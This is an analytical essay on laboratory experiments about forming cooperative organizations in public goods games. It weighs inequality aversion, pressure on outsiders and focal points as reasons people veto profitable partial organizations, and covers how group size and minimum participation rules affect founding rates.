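Participants who vote down a profitable partial organization lose money, though the outsider loses more. They may vote no because they dislike earning less than someone who stayed out. They may also be holding out for the outsider to join in the next round. Or they may have come to expect an organization of all four, because "everyone" is the easiest size to settle on without talking.

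### A dislike of earning less than the outsider

Kosfeld and colleagues explain the refusals by inequality aversion, which is a willingness to give up money to avoid earning less, or more, than others. They use a model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. If player i earns u_i, that player's utility is

U_i = u_i − α_i/(n − 1) · Σ max(u_j − u_i, 0) − β_i/(n − 1) · Σ max(u_i − u_j, 0),

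where both sums run over the other players j. The number α_i measures how much player i minds being behind, and β_i how much they mind being ahead. The model assumes that β_i lies between 0 and 1 and is no larger than α_i.

Suppose three of four players are members and the outsider gives nothing. A member earns as much as the other two members and is w + c/3 points behind the outsider. The member's utility is therefore

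3aw − c/3 − (α_i/3) · (w + c/3).

If the vote fails and nobody gives anything, everyone earns w and nobody is behind. A participant is then better off refusing if

α_i > 3 · (3aw − c/3 − w) / (w + c/3).

At a = 0.4, a member earns 3.33 points more with the organization than without it, but the outsider earns 20.67 points more than the member. The cutoff for α is therefore 3 · 3.33/20.67 = 0.48. A player with this α would give up about 0.16 points to remove each point of the outsider's lead.

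At a = 0.65, the outsider's lead is still 20.67 points, because members and outsiders get the same return from the project. But a participant who refuses now gives up 18.33 points, which raises the cutoff to 3 · 18.33/20.67 = 2.66. The 2009 article gives 2.23, but its general formula also yields 2.66, and 2.23 is the correct value for a return of 0.6. Kosfeld and colleagues call the treatment "IF60" in a few places in their 2006 working paper, so the number may be left over from an earlier plan. The correction makes refusals at the higher return harder to explain, because a participant who refuses has to dislike being behind even more than the article implies.

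### How many such players a group needs

One player with a high α can block any organization they have offered to join. But one such player is not enough to make the grand organization stable, because if that player left, the other three would go ahead without them.

With two such players in a group of four, any three participants include at least one of them. Anyone who leaves the grand organization can therefore expect the others to refuse to continue. Based on this idea, Proposition 3 of the 2009 article shows that the grand organization is a strict equilibrium if and only if at least two players have an α above the cutoff. The proposition assumes that nobody minds being ahead enough to contribute as an outsider.

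No partial organization can be an equilibrium if at least n − 1 players have an α above this threshold, but fewer can be enough. At a = 0.4, two are enough because two-member organizations lose money anyway. At a = 0.65, a two-member organization is profitable, but its members earn less than the two outsiders and only 5 points more than they would with no organization. By the same calculation, anyone with an α above 0.36 would refuse it.

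This removes the main weakness of the disciplinary strategy, because a player with a high enough α prefers to carry out the threat to vote no.

Detemple and Kosfeld (2023), in *Fairness and Inequality in Institution Formation*, an earlier version of their study of group size, compared their results with estimates of α from a 2011 experiment by Blanco, Engelmann and Normann. About 26 percent of the people in that experiment minded being behind enough to refuse an organization that included at least three-quarters of a group. With the return of 0.6 in Detemple and Kosfeld's groups of four, a person would refuse a three-member organization if their α were above 1.91. If 26 percent of people are above that cutoff, fewer than three in ten groups of four contain at least two of them.

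Under the model, then, the grand organization would be a strict equilibrium in only a minority of groups when the return is high. The model also assumes that players know one another's preferences. Real players have to learn those preferences by seeing organizations fail, which may partly explain why grand organizations took several rounds to appear.

The other parameter, β, affects what outsiders do. An outsider who gives up a point gets back a points and reduces their lead over every member by one point, so players with β above 1 − a prefer to give everything even when nobody can make them. That makes partial organizations more attractive to members and refusals less likely. These outsiders still have a small advantage because they avoid the running cost. At a = 0.4, they earn 32 points while each member earns 31.33, and they would earn 31.50 in the grand organization. Joining is better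 for them only if β is above 0.75, or 1 − 1/n in general. By Proposition 4, the grand organization is a strict equilibrium if at least two players have an α above the cutoff and every player with β above 1 − a also has β above 1 − 1/n. If all players have β above 1 − a, only the condition on β matters.

### What happens when outsiders gain more?

If people refuse because they dislike earning less than an outsider, they should refuse more often when the gap is larger. Two experiments with groups of ten provide evidence on this. Instead of voting, players decided one at a time whether to join. Once enough others had stayed out, a player could block the organization by staying out too.

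In *Not It*, McEvoy gave each player 8 experimental dollars, with ten worth one US dollar. Each contribution paid all ten players 3 and cost the contributor 7 in one treatment and about 15 in the other. An organization needed at least three members to be profitable at the lower cost and six at the higher cost. If enough players joined, members contributed automatically. If not, nobody contributed and everyone earned 8. Players had 60 seconds to join or opt out and could see how many others had joined, opted out or not yet decided.

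Players who care only about money should hurry to opt out. At the lower cost, the first seven can opt out safely, and the last three have to join or lose the organization. At the higher cost, the first four can opt out and the last six have to join. Players never followed this exact order at the lower cost, and did so in only 4 of 52 cases at the higher cost.

At the higher cost, at least half of the players in each of the first four positions opted out, while at the lower cost most of the early deciders joined. Organizations formed in 96.2 percent of cases at the lower cost and 61.5 percent at the higher cost. Of the organizations that formed, 88 percent had exactly the required six members at the higher cost, while 30 percent had exactly the required three at the lower cost.

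McEvoy could not tell why so many organizations failed at the higher cost. Players may have been willing to lose money to stop others from free riding, or a group may find it harder to get six members than three. A coordination failure seems less likely than usual, since players could see when their decision was pivotal. The software also recorded only one decision at a time, so two players could not accidentally opt out at the same moment.

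In *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, McEvoy and Stranlund (2016) separated the two changes. They kept the data from the two treatments above and added two more treatments, so that each minimum size appears with both a small and a large gap between members and outsiders. Each treatment had 40 participants who played 13 rounds, which gives 52 cases. The table shows earnings for an organization of the minimum size. I calculated the α column by applying the Fehr–Schmidt formula to those earnings.

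| Members needed | Outsider's lead | Member earns | Outsider earns | A pivotal player refuses if α is above | Organizations formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 0.37 | 96.2% |
| 3 | 15 | 11 | 26 | 0.26 | 75.0% |
| 6 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 0.64 | 86.5% |
| 6 | 15 | 11 | 26 | 0.45 | 61.5% |

With the minimum size held constant, the larger gap reduced the share of organizations that formed by 21 percentage points when three members were needed and by 25 when six were. Yet members gained 3 dollars over having no organization in the treatments with the larger gap, compared with 2 dollars in those with the smaller gap. A player who cared only about their own earnings would have had more reason to join, so these drops are good evidence that people mind how much outsiders earn.

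The original treatments took place at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the new ones at Appalachian State University, so both comparisons above are between students at different universities. But the larger gap was at Appalachian State in one comparison and at Amherst in the other. If students at one university were simply less cooperative, that would make one drop look larger and the other smaller, so it couldn't produce both.

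The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because the tests treat the 52 cases in each treatment as separate observations, although the same 40 people produced all of them. In these tests, the drop with three members is clearly significant, and the p-value for the drop with six ranges from 0.003 to 0.051 depending on the method.

The model's predictions are less accurate when the minimum size changes. Fewer organizations formed at both gaps when six members were needed, though these differences are smaller and mostly not significant. McEvoy and Stranlund had expected more to form, because there would be fewer outsiders to resent. They did predict the fall from 96.2 to 61.5 percent between the two original treatments, but they considered only how much members mind the inequality and not how much they gain. When both are included, the cutoff is slightly higher in the treatment with more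 failures, so there should have been slightly fewer refusals in that treatment.

McEvoy and Stranlund suspect that larger organizations are harder to coordinate. It may also matter that six people, rather than three, have to accept earning less than the players who stay out. With a minimum of three, the organization can form even if seven of the ten players stay out, and those seven may well include the players who mind inequality most. In the 2009 experiment, by contrast, every participant had a veto.

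Inequality can also arise because some members benefit more from cooperation than others, as in the groups Schildberg-Hörisch and co-authors studied. Inequality-averse players often objected to institutions that did nothing about these differences, even when objecting cost every player money.

### Refusal as pressure on the outsider

Groups in the 2009 experiment stayed together for 20 rounds, so people could gain in later rounds by refusing a partial organization if the refusal led outsiders to join. At a = 0.4, a single round of the grand organization makes up for refusing a three-member organization. At a = 0.65, it takes at least two rounds, because people lose 18.33 points by refusing and each round of the grand organization brings them 13.17 points more than a three-member organization would.

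Outsiders often offer to join after the others refuse to form an organization without them. In groups of four, Detemple and Kosfeld found that outsiders did so 45 percent of the time in the next round. We can't say how much of this the refusal caused unless we know how often outsiders join after the others have gone ahead without them.

Suppose, generously, that the whole 45 percent is due to the refusal, and that participants accept the smaller organization from then on if refusing doesn't work. On average, a refusal then recoups its cost if at least one round is left to play at the lower return, or at least four at the higher return. This fits the last five rounds of the 2009 experiment rather well, when groups at the higher return usually formed the organization without everyone and groups at the lower return usually did not. A fixed dislike of inequality does not explain why refusals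 at the higher return became rarer, unless the players who minded inequality most had stopped offering to join.

The last round is a better test because nobody can gain anything later by refusing. If participants refused only to put pressure on outsiders, they would accept every profitable organization in round 20. But at the higher return, five of the 11 groups had no organization in that round.

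We can work out from the 2006 working paper that at least three of these five groups turned down a profitable organization. At this return, any organization of two or more players is profitable. In the last round, 32 of the 44 players offered to join one. The three grand organizations account for 12 of these offers and the three partial ones for at most 9, which leaves at least 11 in the five groups without an organization. Three of these offers came from a group that Kosfeld and colleagues describe, where the three participants rejected an organization after the fourth player stayed out for the first time. The other four groups had at least 8 offers between them, and since each group has only four players, at least two of these groups must have had two or more offers.

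So at least three groups voted down a profitable organization when it was too late to influence anyone, and at the return where refusing gave up the most money. Some may have refused out of habit, and one or two may have rejected a grand organization, which has no free riders to resent. But the hope of bringing an outsider back can't explain any of these votes.

A cleaner test would put strangers together for a single round, or form new groups after every round. If participants still refused three-member organizations about as often, we could conclude that pressure has little to do with the refusals. If they accepted nearly all of them, the refusals in fixed groups would look like bargaining. Forming new groups each round would be more informative than playing a single round, because participants in the 2009 experiment voted down many grand organizations before they had learned the game.

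The experiments with groups of ten come close to this. Each session had 20 people, and the software formed new groups after every round so that the same ten never played together twice. Across the four treatments, about 20 percent of organizations still failed, and 38 percent did in the treatment with six members and the larger gap. People will therefore block profitable organizations even when they won't face the same group again. But they met about half of the others again in the next round, so someone could still have refused in the hope of changing how the whole session behaved. These players also did not vote, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often participants in the 2009 game would refuse among strangers.

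### "Everyone" as the obvious target

A focal point is an outcome that people expect one another to choose because it stands out. Kosfeld and colleagues say "everyone joins" may have been one, but that this can't be the only explanation because participants so often rejected smaller, profitable organizations. When participants vote, they already know how many others have offered to join, so they don't have to guess the organization's size.

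I think this reply is right about most of the problem but omits one possibility. If players have come to share an "all or nothing" rule, each participant can expect someone else to vote no, in which case voting no doesn't reduce their own earnings. A focal point could therefore lead players to refuse even if they don't care about fairness.

The individual votes in Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment are evidence against this. When at least three-quarters of the group had offered to join, most participants voted yes every time, and only about a fifth always voted no. If everyone had followed an all-or-nothing rule, voting no would have been the norm. Instead, a minority voted no, and because most of the others voted yes, those no votes often blocked the organization and cost the people who cast them money.

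McEvoy and Stranlund raise a different doubt about the 2009 result. Players offered to join before the vote, without knowing what they would earn, and this uncertainty may have produced the large organizations. The uncertainty could explain why so many players offered to join, but participants knew the size of the organization when they turned it down.

Wanting to maximize the group's total earnings also doesn't explain the refusals. People who wanted this would prefer the grand organization to a smaller one, but they would still prefer a smaller one to none.

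### Which observations separate the explanations?

At a = 0.65 in the 2009 experiment, groups refused organizations of two and of three about equally often, while the Fehr–Schmidt model predicts far more objections to organizations of two. These refusal rates aren't directly comparable, because an organization of three needs three yes votes instead of two. If we assume that participants vote independently and are all equally likely to vote no, we can calculate how likely each of them was to object.

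| Return | Participants | Gain per member over no organization | α above which a player refuses | Votes that failed | Implied chance that a participant votes no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2 | 5 | 0.36 | 63% | 39% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3.33 | 0.48 | 77% | 39% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 18.33 | 2.66 | 63% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 11.50 | never | 31% | 9% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 31.50 | never | 9% | 2% |

Participants objected least when the organization included everyone, and they objected to partial organizations less often when refusing cost them more. Inequality aversion predicts this pattern. Refusing in order to pressure outsiders to join would produce much the same pattern, since it is also a better investment when refusing costs less. A rule of accepting only organizations that include everyone would not by itself make people more willing to accept a three-member organization at the higher return than at the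 lower one.

The cutoff at the higher return is more than five times the cutoff at the lower return, but the implied chance of a no vote falls only from 39 to 28 percent. These figures are rough because the same people voted repeatedly in the same groups.

Much of the other evidence fits all three explanations. Players would expect everyone to join if they knew that others disliked free riding, if they expected outsiders to give in, or if "everyone" seemed the obvious size. All three explanations also fit the growing number of grand organizations and the fact that groups reject organizations of three and then accept organizations of four.

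Political examples are at least as ambiguous. Kosfeld and colleagues mention that in 2006 a scientific council advised the Dutch government not to follow the Kyoto criteria too closely, partly because large countries like the United States had not ratified the protocol. The council could have thought the arrangement unfair, wanted to put pressure on Washington, or doubted that the protocol would achieve much without the United States.

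Laboratory evidence best supports the explanation that a minority of people strongly dislike earning less than outsiders, and that in fixed groups the hope that outsiders will come back reinforces this dislike. How strong the dislike is seems to depend on the setting, since Gerber and colleagues found that groups in Hamburg often tolerated three-member organizations.

It is also unclear whether participants object to the unequal earnings or to the outsider's decision to stay out. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, only final earnings matter, so members should mind an outsider who was left out by chance as much as one who chose to stay out. But participants may instead want to punish that choice. At the lower return, a participant who votes no can take 24 points from the outsider while giving up only 3.33. An experiment could separate these motives by having a computer pick the outsider at random.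 If participants then accepted three-member organizations, their objection would have been to the outsider's decision.

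## Does the result hold in groups larger than four?

Most of the agreements that inspired the 2009 experiment have far more than four parties, so Detemple and Kosfeld ran the game with groups of 4, 8 and 12 players. Groups of four had an organization in 39 percent of rounds, groups of eight in 15 percent and groups of twelve in 11 percent. Yet players were about as willing to offer to join in groups of twelve as in groups of four, and most voted for organizations that left only a few people out. Larger groups failed to found organizations mainly because so many people had to agree at once.

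### Making groups of different sizes comparable

The experiment ran online in August and September 2020, with 308 people from the subject pool of Goethe University Frankfurt. They joined a Zoom meeting with cameras and microphones off and never learned who was in their group. There were 14 groups of four, 15 of eight and 11 of twelve. Groups stayed together for 20 rounds, and players were paid for one randomly drawn round. Before the first round, players could try out organizations of different sizes and see what members and outsiders would earn, so they could learn which ones were profitable.

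The rules were otherwise those of 2009. Each player had 10 points per round, and each member paid 1 point towards the organization.

If the marginal per capita return had stayed at 0.6 in every group, the larger groups would have had much more to gain. A point in the project would have been worth 2.4 points to a group of four and 7.2 to a group of twelve, and two members would have been enough for a profitable organization in both. Detemple and Kosfeld instead kept the total at 2.4 and divided it among the players, which gives returns of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. If s of n players are members and outsiders give nothing, the payoffs are

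member: 24 · (s/n) − 1

outsider: 10 + 24 · (s/n).

Whether members profit depends only on the share of the group that joins. A member earns more than 10 points, the payoff when nobody contributes, if that share is above 11/24, or about 46 percent. The smallest profitable organization therefore has two members in a group of four, four in a group of eight and six in a group of twelve.

| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
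|---|---|---|
| Half the group (2 of 4, 4 of 8, 6 of 12) | 11 | 22 |
| Three quarters (3 of 4, 6 of 8, 9 of 12) | 17 | 28 |
| 7 of 8 | 20 | 31 |
| 11 of 12 | 21 | 32 |
| Everyone | 23 | – |

Players who care only about money should found an organization that includes half the group, whatever the group's size. If larger groups behave differently, the cause must be something other than the organization's profitability.

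The design can't hold every incentive constant, though. A player who leaves a grand organization that survives the departure gains 5 points in a group of four, 8 in a group of eight and 9 in a group of twelve. This gain grows because players in larger groups get back less of their own contribution. For the same reason, the net loss from voluntarily contributing a point rises from 0.4 points in a group of four to 0.8 in a group of twelve.

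The printed instructions are also inconsistent. They give the return for twelve players as 0.15, for a total of 1.8, but state that each point raises the group's earnings by 2.4, which requires a return of 0.20. The 0.15 is probably a misprint. In their 2023 version, Detemple and Kosfeld calculate that a player with α above 2.33 would refuse a nine-member organization in a group of twelve. That threshold is correct for a return of 0.20, while 0.15 would give 0.83. The instructions contain at least one similar slip, a reference to twelve "other" members in a group of twelve.

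The public data files should show which return the software used. If it was 0.15, an organization needed eight members instead of six to be profitable, and the results for groups of twelve partly reflect a less valuable project. The results for groups of eight would not be affected.

### What the larger groups did

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an organization | 109 of 280 (39%) | 44 of 300 (15%) | 25 of 220 (11%) |
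| Average contribution, out of 10 | 5.99 | 3.17 | 2.40 |
| Contribution with an organization | 9.16 | 9.24 | 8.65 |
| Contribution after a failed vote | 3.70 | 2.15 | 1.60 |

Groups of four differed significantly from both larger sizes in founding and in contributions. Groups of eight and twelve did not differ significantly. Practice helped a little at every size but did not eliminate the difference. In rounds 11 to 20, groups of four, eight and twelve had an organization 43, 17 and 15 percent of the time, respectively.

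The lower rate of founding organizations explains only about half of the fall in contributions. If groups of twelve had founded organizations as often as groups of four, but had still given what they actually gave with and without one, they would have averaged about 4.3 points, roughly halfway between their actual 2.40 and the 5.99 in groups of four. The rest comes from players giving less when there was no organization. Detemple and Kosfeld point to earlier experiments, going back to Isaac and Walker in 1988, in which larger groups cooperated less when each player's return was lower. Repeated failed votes may also have discouraged participants, who gave less in groups where more votes failed. But less cooperative groups would also have had more failed votes, and there was no control treatment without the option to found an organization, so we can't separate these effects.

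The next table divides the proposals by how many players had offered to join. "Near-complete" means that an organization includes at least three quarters of the group but not everyone. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand: share of proposals | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Grand: founded | 60 of 99 (61%) | 30 of 35 (86%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
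| Near-complete: share of proposals | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| Near-complete: founded | 32 of 72 (44%) | 10 of 95 (11%) | 12 of 94 (13%) |
| Smaller: share of proposals | 36% | 56% | 55% |
| Smaller: founded | 17 of 97 (18%) | 4 of 167 (2%) | 10 of 121 (8%) |

When put to a vote, grand organizations usually passed at every group size, and the differences between their founding rates are not significant. The 60 percent rate for groups of twelve comes from just five votes in two groups. But larger groups hardly ever got to vote on a grand organization, and they rejected nearly all the near-complete organizations they proposed instead.

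When at least one player had offered to join, groups of four founded an organization 41 percent of the time and groups of eight 15 percent. Groups of eight differed both in the proposals they made and in how often they accepted them, and either difference alone would have lowered the rate much less. If groups of eight had made their own proposals but accepted each type as often as groups of four did, their rate would have been about 31 percent. If they had made the same proposals as groups of four but kept their own acceptance rates, it would have been about 35 percent. Groups of eight seldom got every player to offer to join and seldom accepted a smaller organization, whereas groups of four that fell short of full membership still had a fair chance of founding an organization of three.

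### How closely do the new groups of four match the old ones?

Detemple and Kosfeld write that their groups of four largely replicate the 2009 results. Their return of 0.6 lies between the two that Kosfeld and colleagues used, so we might expect the new results to lie between the old ones.

| Groups of four | 2009, return 0.4 | 2020, return 0.6 | 2009, return 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an organization | 43% | 39% | 61% |
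| Rounds in which all four offered | 52% | 35% | 45% |
| Organizations of three that passed | 23% | 44% | 37% |
| Grand organizations that passed | 69% | 61% | 91% |
| Founded organizations that were grand | 83% | 55% | 68% |

In every row, the new result falls outside the old range and shows a weaker "all or nothing" pattern. Players were less likely to get everyone to join, less likely to approve the grand organization when they did, and more willing to go ahead with three members. Experience didn't make the new groups much more like the old ones. In rounds 11 to 20, they approved 63 percent of grand organizations, whereas the 2009 groups approved at least 90 percent in their last five rounds.

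The main finding recurred. Grand organizations passed more often than organizations of three, and the average organization included 83 percent of the group, well above the half that money-maximizing players should choose. Chance could account for much of the difference between the new and 2009 results, since each treatment had only 11 to 14 groups. The setting also changed from a laboratory in Amsterdam to people's homes in Germany. Still, the new data support a milder version of the 2009 result, in which people prefer the grand organization but accept an organization of three almost half the time.

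In the 2023 version of the study, Detemple and Kosfeld attribute the failed votes on grand organizations to single individuals who occasionally voted no. Almost all participants voted for the grand organization every time, but one no vote in a group of four was enough to block it.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

The experiment recorded individual votes, which show what people wanted separately from what their groups did. Across all three group sizes, 254 people voted at least once on a near-complete organization. Between 42 and 54 percent of them, depending on group size, voted yes every time. About 20 percent, whom Detemple and Kosfeld call naysayers, voted no every time. The share of naysayers was 19 percent in groups of four, 24 percent in groups of eight and 16 percent in groups of twelve, but these differences are not significant.

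If each participant independently has a 20 percent chance of being a naysayer, an organization with three participants avoids a naysayer's veto with probability 0.8³, or 51 percent. That probability falls to 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, with seven participants and to 0.8¹¹, or 9 percent, with eleven. The founding rate can therefore fall sharply as the number of participants rises, even if individuals are just as cooperative.

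The table compares this with what happened when exactly one player stayed out.

| | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 | 11 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No naysayers, if each participant has a 20% chance of being one | 51% | 21% | 9% |
| Individual votes in favor | 76% | 70% | 90% |
| Everyone votes yes, if votes are independent at that rate | 44% | 8% | 31% |
| Organizations founded | 44% | 12% | 28% |

The 20 percent calculation roughly predicts the drop from four to eight players. Actual founding rates were somewhat lower, as expected, since naysayers were more common in groups of eight and other people also occasionally voted no. The calculation underestimates how often organizations of eleven were founded. Only eight of the eleven groups of twelve ever proposed one, and groups in which eleven people offer to join are probably more agreeable than most. Groups of twelve founded 13 percent of the organizations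 of nine to eleven that they proposed, close to the 9 to 13 percent that the calculation gives for those sizes.

The calculation based on actual votes fits well at all three group sizes. In groups of eight, participants voted for seven-member organizations 70 percent of the time, yet their groups rejected 88 percent of them. Most participants were willing to accept a single free rider, although the group outcomes alone might suggest that people in larger groups are not.

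The same correction applies to the 2009 experiment. If votes were independent, the 23 percent founding rate among three participants at the lower return implies that each approved about 61 percent of the time, because 0.61³ is about 0.23. The typical participant was therefore more likely than not to accept a partial organization, even though most such votes failed. At the same approval rate, seven participants would found an organization 3 percent of the time, and eleven less than 1 percent of the time.

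A unanimous vote among many people requires each person to be very likely to vote yes. For an organization to pass half the time, each participant must vote yes with a probability of 79 percent if there are three participants, 91 percent if there are seven and 94 percent if there are eleven.

Votes in the same group are not independent, because the same people vote together round after round, and one naysayer can defeat every near-complete organization in their group. It is therefore also useful to count the groups that had at least one naysayer. If 20 percent of people are naysayers, 59 percent of groups of four should have at least one, compared with 83 percent of groups of eight and 93 percent of groups of twelve. Among groups that voted on a near-complete organization at least once, the actual figures were 42, 77 and 90 percent.

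Detemple and Kosfeld also report that groups with a naysayer founded far fewer near-complete organizations. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because it is partly true by definition. Naysayers are people who voted no every time, so under unanimity every vote they took part in failed. The founding rate fell sharply as group size increased, but the share of naysayers did not rise, and this result is more informative.

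Even with similar voting patterns, people in organizations of different sizes may differ somewhat in what they would do if the decision were theirs alone. At the approval rates in the table, a participant's vote could decide the outcome about 58 percent of the time in an organization of three, but only 12 percent of the time in an organization of seven. When a vote is unlikely to matter, a participant can vote yes despite being reluctant, or vote no just to express annoyance, with little risk of changing the outcome.

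### What do naysayers object to?

Confusion doesn't seem to explain the no votes. When everyone had offered to join, naysayers approved the organization 96 to 100 percent of the time. They did about as well as other participants on the control questions and did not differ significantly in age, sex or field of study. Disappointment that someone had stayed out evidently doesn't explain the no votes either, since naysayers predicted on average that only 55 percent of the group would offer to join, compared with 68 percent for other participants.

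The inequality-aversion model has trouble explaining why participants in larger groups reject organizations that include all but one player. The model averages the earnings gaps over all other players, so one outsider matters less when ten other members earn the same as the player. The organization is also more profitable in a larger group. By the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a participant rejects such an organization if their α is above 1.9 in a group of four, 6.4 in a group of eight and 11 in a group of twelve. If inequality aversion drove the votes, approval should have risen steadily with group size. It was 76 percent in groups of four, 70 percent in groups of eight and 90 percent in groups of twelve, and the differences are not statistically significant.

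Detemple and Kosfeld suggest that inequality aversion may not be the main reason for the votes, or that the people who object may be so averse to inequality that they would refuse at any of these cutoffs. Their comparison with the estimates of α from Blanco, Engelmann and Normann's experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because it uses the lower cutoffs for organizations that include exactly three quarters of the group. A person who also refuses organizations of seven or eleven members would need a much higher α.

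It seems more likely that naysayers object to free riding as such, and that one free rider bothers them about as much in a group of twelve as in a group of four. If so, the averaging in the model is wrong, but its central idea, that some people pay to avoid being exploited, could still be right. In this experiment, only one round in 20 counted, so a participant who blocked an organization of three gave up only about 21 euro cents in expected earnings.

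### Why larger groups rarely got everyone to join

In the 2009 experiment, voting down a near-complete organization sometimes led an outsider to join, and the group could then found a grand organization. Detemple and Kosfeld find that outsiders responded this way less often in larger groups. After a failed vote, an outsider offered to join in the next round 45 percent of the time in groups of four, but only 28 percent of the time in groups of eight and twelve. In rounds 11 to 20, the rates were 48 percent in groups of four, 22 percent in groups of eight and 26 percent in groups of twelve, so slower learning alone does not explain the difference.

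Detemple and Kosfeld conclude that people in larger groups are less willing to bind themselves, but their averages don't clearly show this. When at least one player offered to join, the average share of the group that did so was 72 percent in groups of four, 64 percent in groups of eight and 69 percent in groups of twelve. How firmly players stuck to their roles varied more with group size. Willing players offered again after a rejection 86 percent of the time in groups of four, 89 percent in groups of eight and 92 percent in groups of twelve, and unwilling players were also less likely to change their minds in larger groups.

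A grand organization also requires unanimity at this stage, because every player must offer in the same round. If each of twelve players independently offers with a probability of 69 percent, all of them do so about 1 percent of the time. Under the same assumption of independence, the next table shows the chance that everyone offers in the round after one player has stayed out.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
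|---|---|---|---|
| All previous participants offer again | 64% | 44% | 40% |
| They do, and so does the outsider, at the actual rate | 29% | 12% | 11% |
| The same, if outsiders changed their minds 45% of the time | 29% | 20% | 18% |

Even if outsiders in larger groups had been as flexible as those in groups of four, full participation would have been less common. With eleven participants who each return 92 percent of the time, at least one will usually drop out. When two players in a group of twelve have stayed out of the organization, both have to change their minds, and the chance at the actual rates is only about 3 percent.

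One possible reason outsiders were more reluctant in larger groups is that they had trouble coordinating. Detemple and Kosfeld reject this because coordination trouble should make it less likely that all outsiders switch together, but should not affect how often each one switches. That argument doesn't seem conclusive to me. An outsider who sees that two others have stayed out may expect them to do so again, and then has little reason to offer to participate, because the grand organization won't form anyway. By contrast, in a group of four with three participants, the only outsider knows that their own decision could complete the group.

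The design also gives players a stronger incentive to stay out in larger groups. In a group of twelve, staying out of an organization that goes ahead earns a player 9 points more than joining it, compared with 5 points more in a group of four. But this can matter only if outsiders think the others might go ahead without them, and they should have doubted that after watching several votes fail.

In an April 2025 draft, Detemple and Kosfeld speculate that people in larger groups may identify less with the group, feel less social pressure and find it easier to excuse themselves. The experiment didn't measure any of these. It does show that outsiders weren't held back by learning that few others were willing to participate. In groups of twelve, outsiders underestimated the number of participants 68 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent in groups of four. They regularly discovered that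 more people had offered than they expected, and most still stayed out in the next round.

Comparing rounds with one outsider to rounds with several would help separate these explanations. If lone outsiders in groups of twelve changed their minds about as often as those in groups of four, coordination would be the likely problem. If they changed their minds only as often as outsiders in rounds with several, the larger temptation or weaker social pressure would be more plausible.

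### Size or the voting rule?

Other experiments suggest that larger groups can cooperate less even without a vote. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of different sizes. They held constant what players earned if everyone cooperated, if nobody did, and if one player deviated from the rest. This removes the growing temptation that complicates Detemple and Kosfeld's comparison. Cooperation still fell as groups grew, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others would do. But their players had no organization to found, so the result is more relevant to the low contributions after failed votes than to the votes themselves.

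But large groups can found organizations under other rules. In McEvoy and Stranlund's experiments, groups of ten did so in 61.5 to 96.2 percent of cases. There was no vote, so opponents could stay out but couldn't block an organization that had enough members without them. The payoffs also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, but it does make it hard to attribute the failures in Frankfurt to group size alone.

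Field studies are also more encouraging about larger groups. Detemple and Kosfeld cite research on communities that manage shared forests, where medium-sized groups of about 60 to 80 households did best at organizing collective action. Those groups may be a biased sample, since successful communities can attract or keep more members. Their members can also talk to one another and often rely on existing authorities, while the players in Frankfurt could do neither.

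The experiment's finding that large groups can't found organizations therefore applies only to strangers who can't communicate, must all agree before anyone is bound, and each get a smaller return as the group grows. Researchers in Tokyo have also tried the unanimity rule with ten players. Requiring full participation from the start would remove the partial organizations that naysayers object to, but in a group of twelve, every player would still have to join.

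## Does it help to require full participation from the start?

The larger groups in Frankfurt had to reach full agreement twice, first on joining and then in the vote. A minimum participation rule removes the vote. Players know from the outset the minimum number who must join. If they reach it, the organization forms and binds everyone who joined; otherwise, nobody is bound. When the whole group must join, a player who stays out knows that there will be no organization to free ride on.

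### What a fixed threshold changes

Gerber and colleagues compared such rules in groups of four, with an endowment of 20 points, a return of 0.4 and no running cost. As in the first example above, each member earns 32 points if all four join. If only three join, each member earns 24 and the outsider earns 44.

If all four players must join, a player whose three partners join gets 32 by joining and 20 by staying out. If any partner stays out, the player's own decision makes no difference, so joining never lowers a player's payoff. In the 2009 game, a player who stayed out could still get 44 if the other three went ahead, which they did 23 percent of the time at the same return.

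If three members are enough, a player gains 12 points by staying out when all three partners join, but loses 4 when exactly two do. As in the 2009 game, every player would like to be the one who stays out while the others join.

Gerber and colleagues show that if players care only about money and don't randomize, every equilibrium has either an organization with exactly the required number of members or no organization. Whoever sets the requirement can therefore choose the organization's size, as long as that size is profitable. The requirement also prevents smaller organizations, which players in the 2009 game could stop only by voting against their own earnings.

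The drawback of requiring full participation is that a single holdout leaves everyone with nothing. If four players each independently have an 80 percent chance of joining, the chance that all four join is only 41 percent, while the chance that at least three join is 82 percent. A looser rule therefore looks much safer, provided people remain just as willing to join.

### Four players in Hamburg

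Gerber and colleagues ran an experiment with 196 people at the University of Hamburg in 2011. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. Seventeen groups played under a rule that all four people must join the organization, and 16 under a rule that at least three must. Another 16 groups first tried for all four and, if that failed, got a second chance in the same round with a threshold of three. The organization's members automatically contributed their endowments to the project.

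| | All four | At least three | Four first, then three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a four-member organization | 57% | 9% | 35% |
| Rounds with a three-member organization | – | 35% | 18% |
| Rounds with any organization | 57% | 44% | 53% |
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 13.6 | 9.3 | 12.4 |
| Average contribution without an organization | 5.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

The three rules did not differ significantly in how often organizations formed, but the looser at-least-three rule produced smaller ones. Contributions were also significantly lower under that rule than under the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

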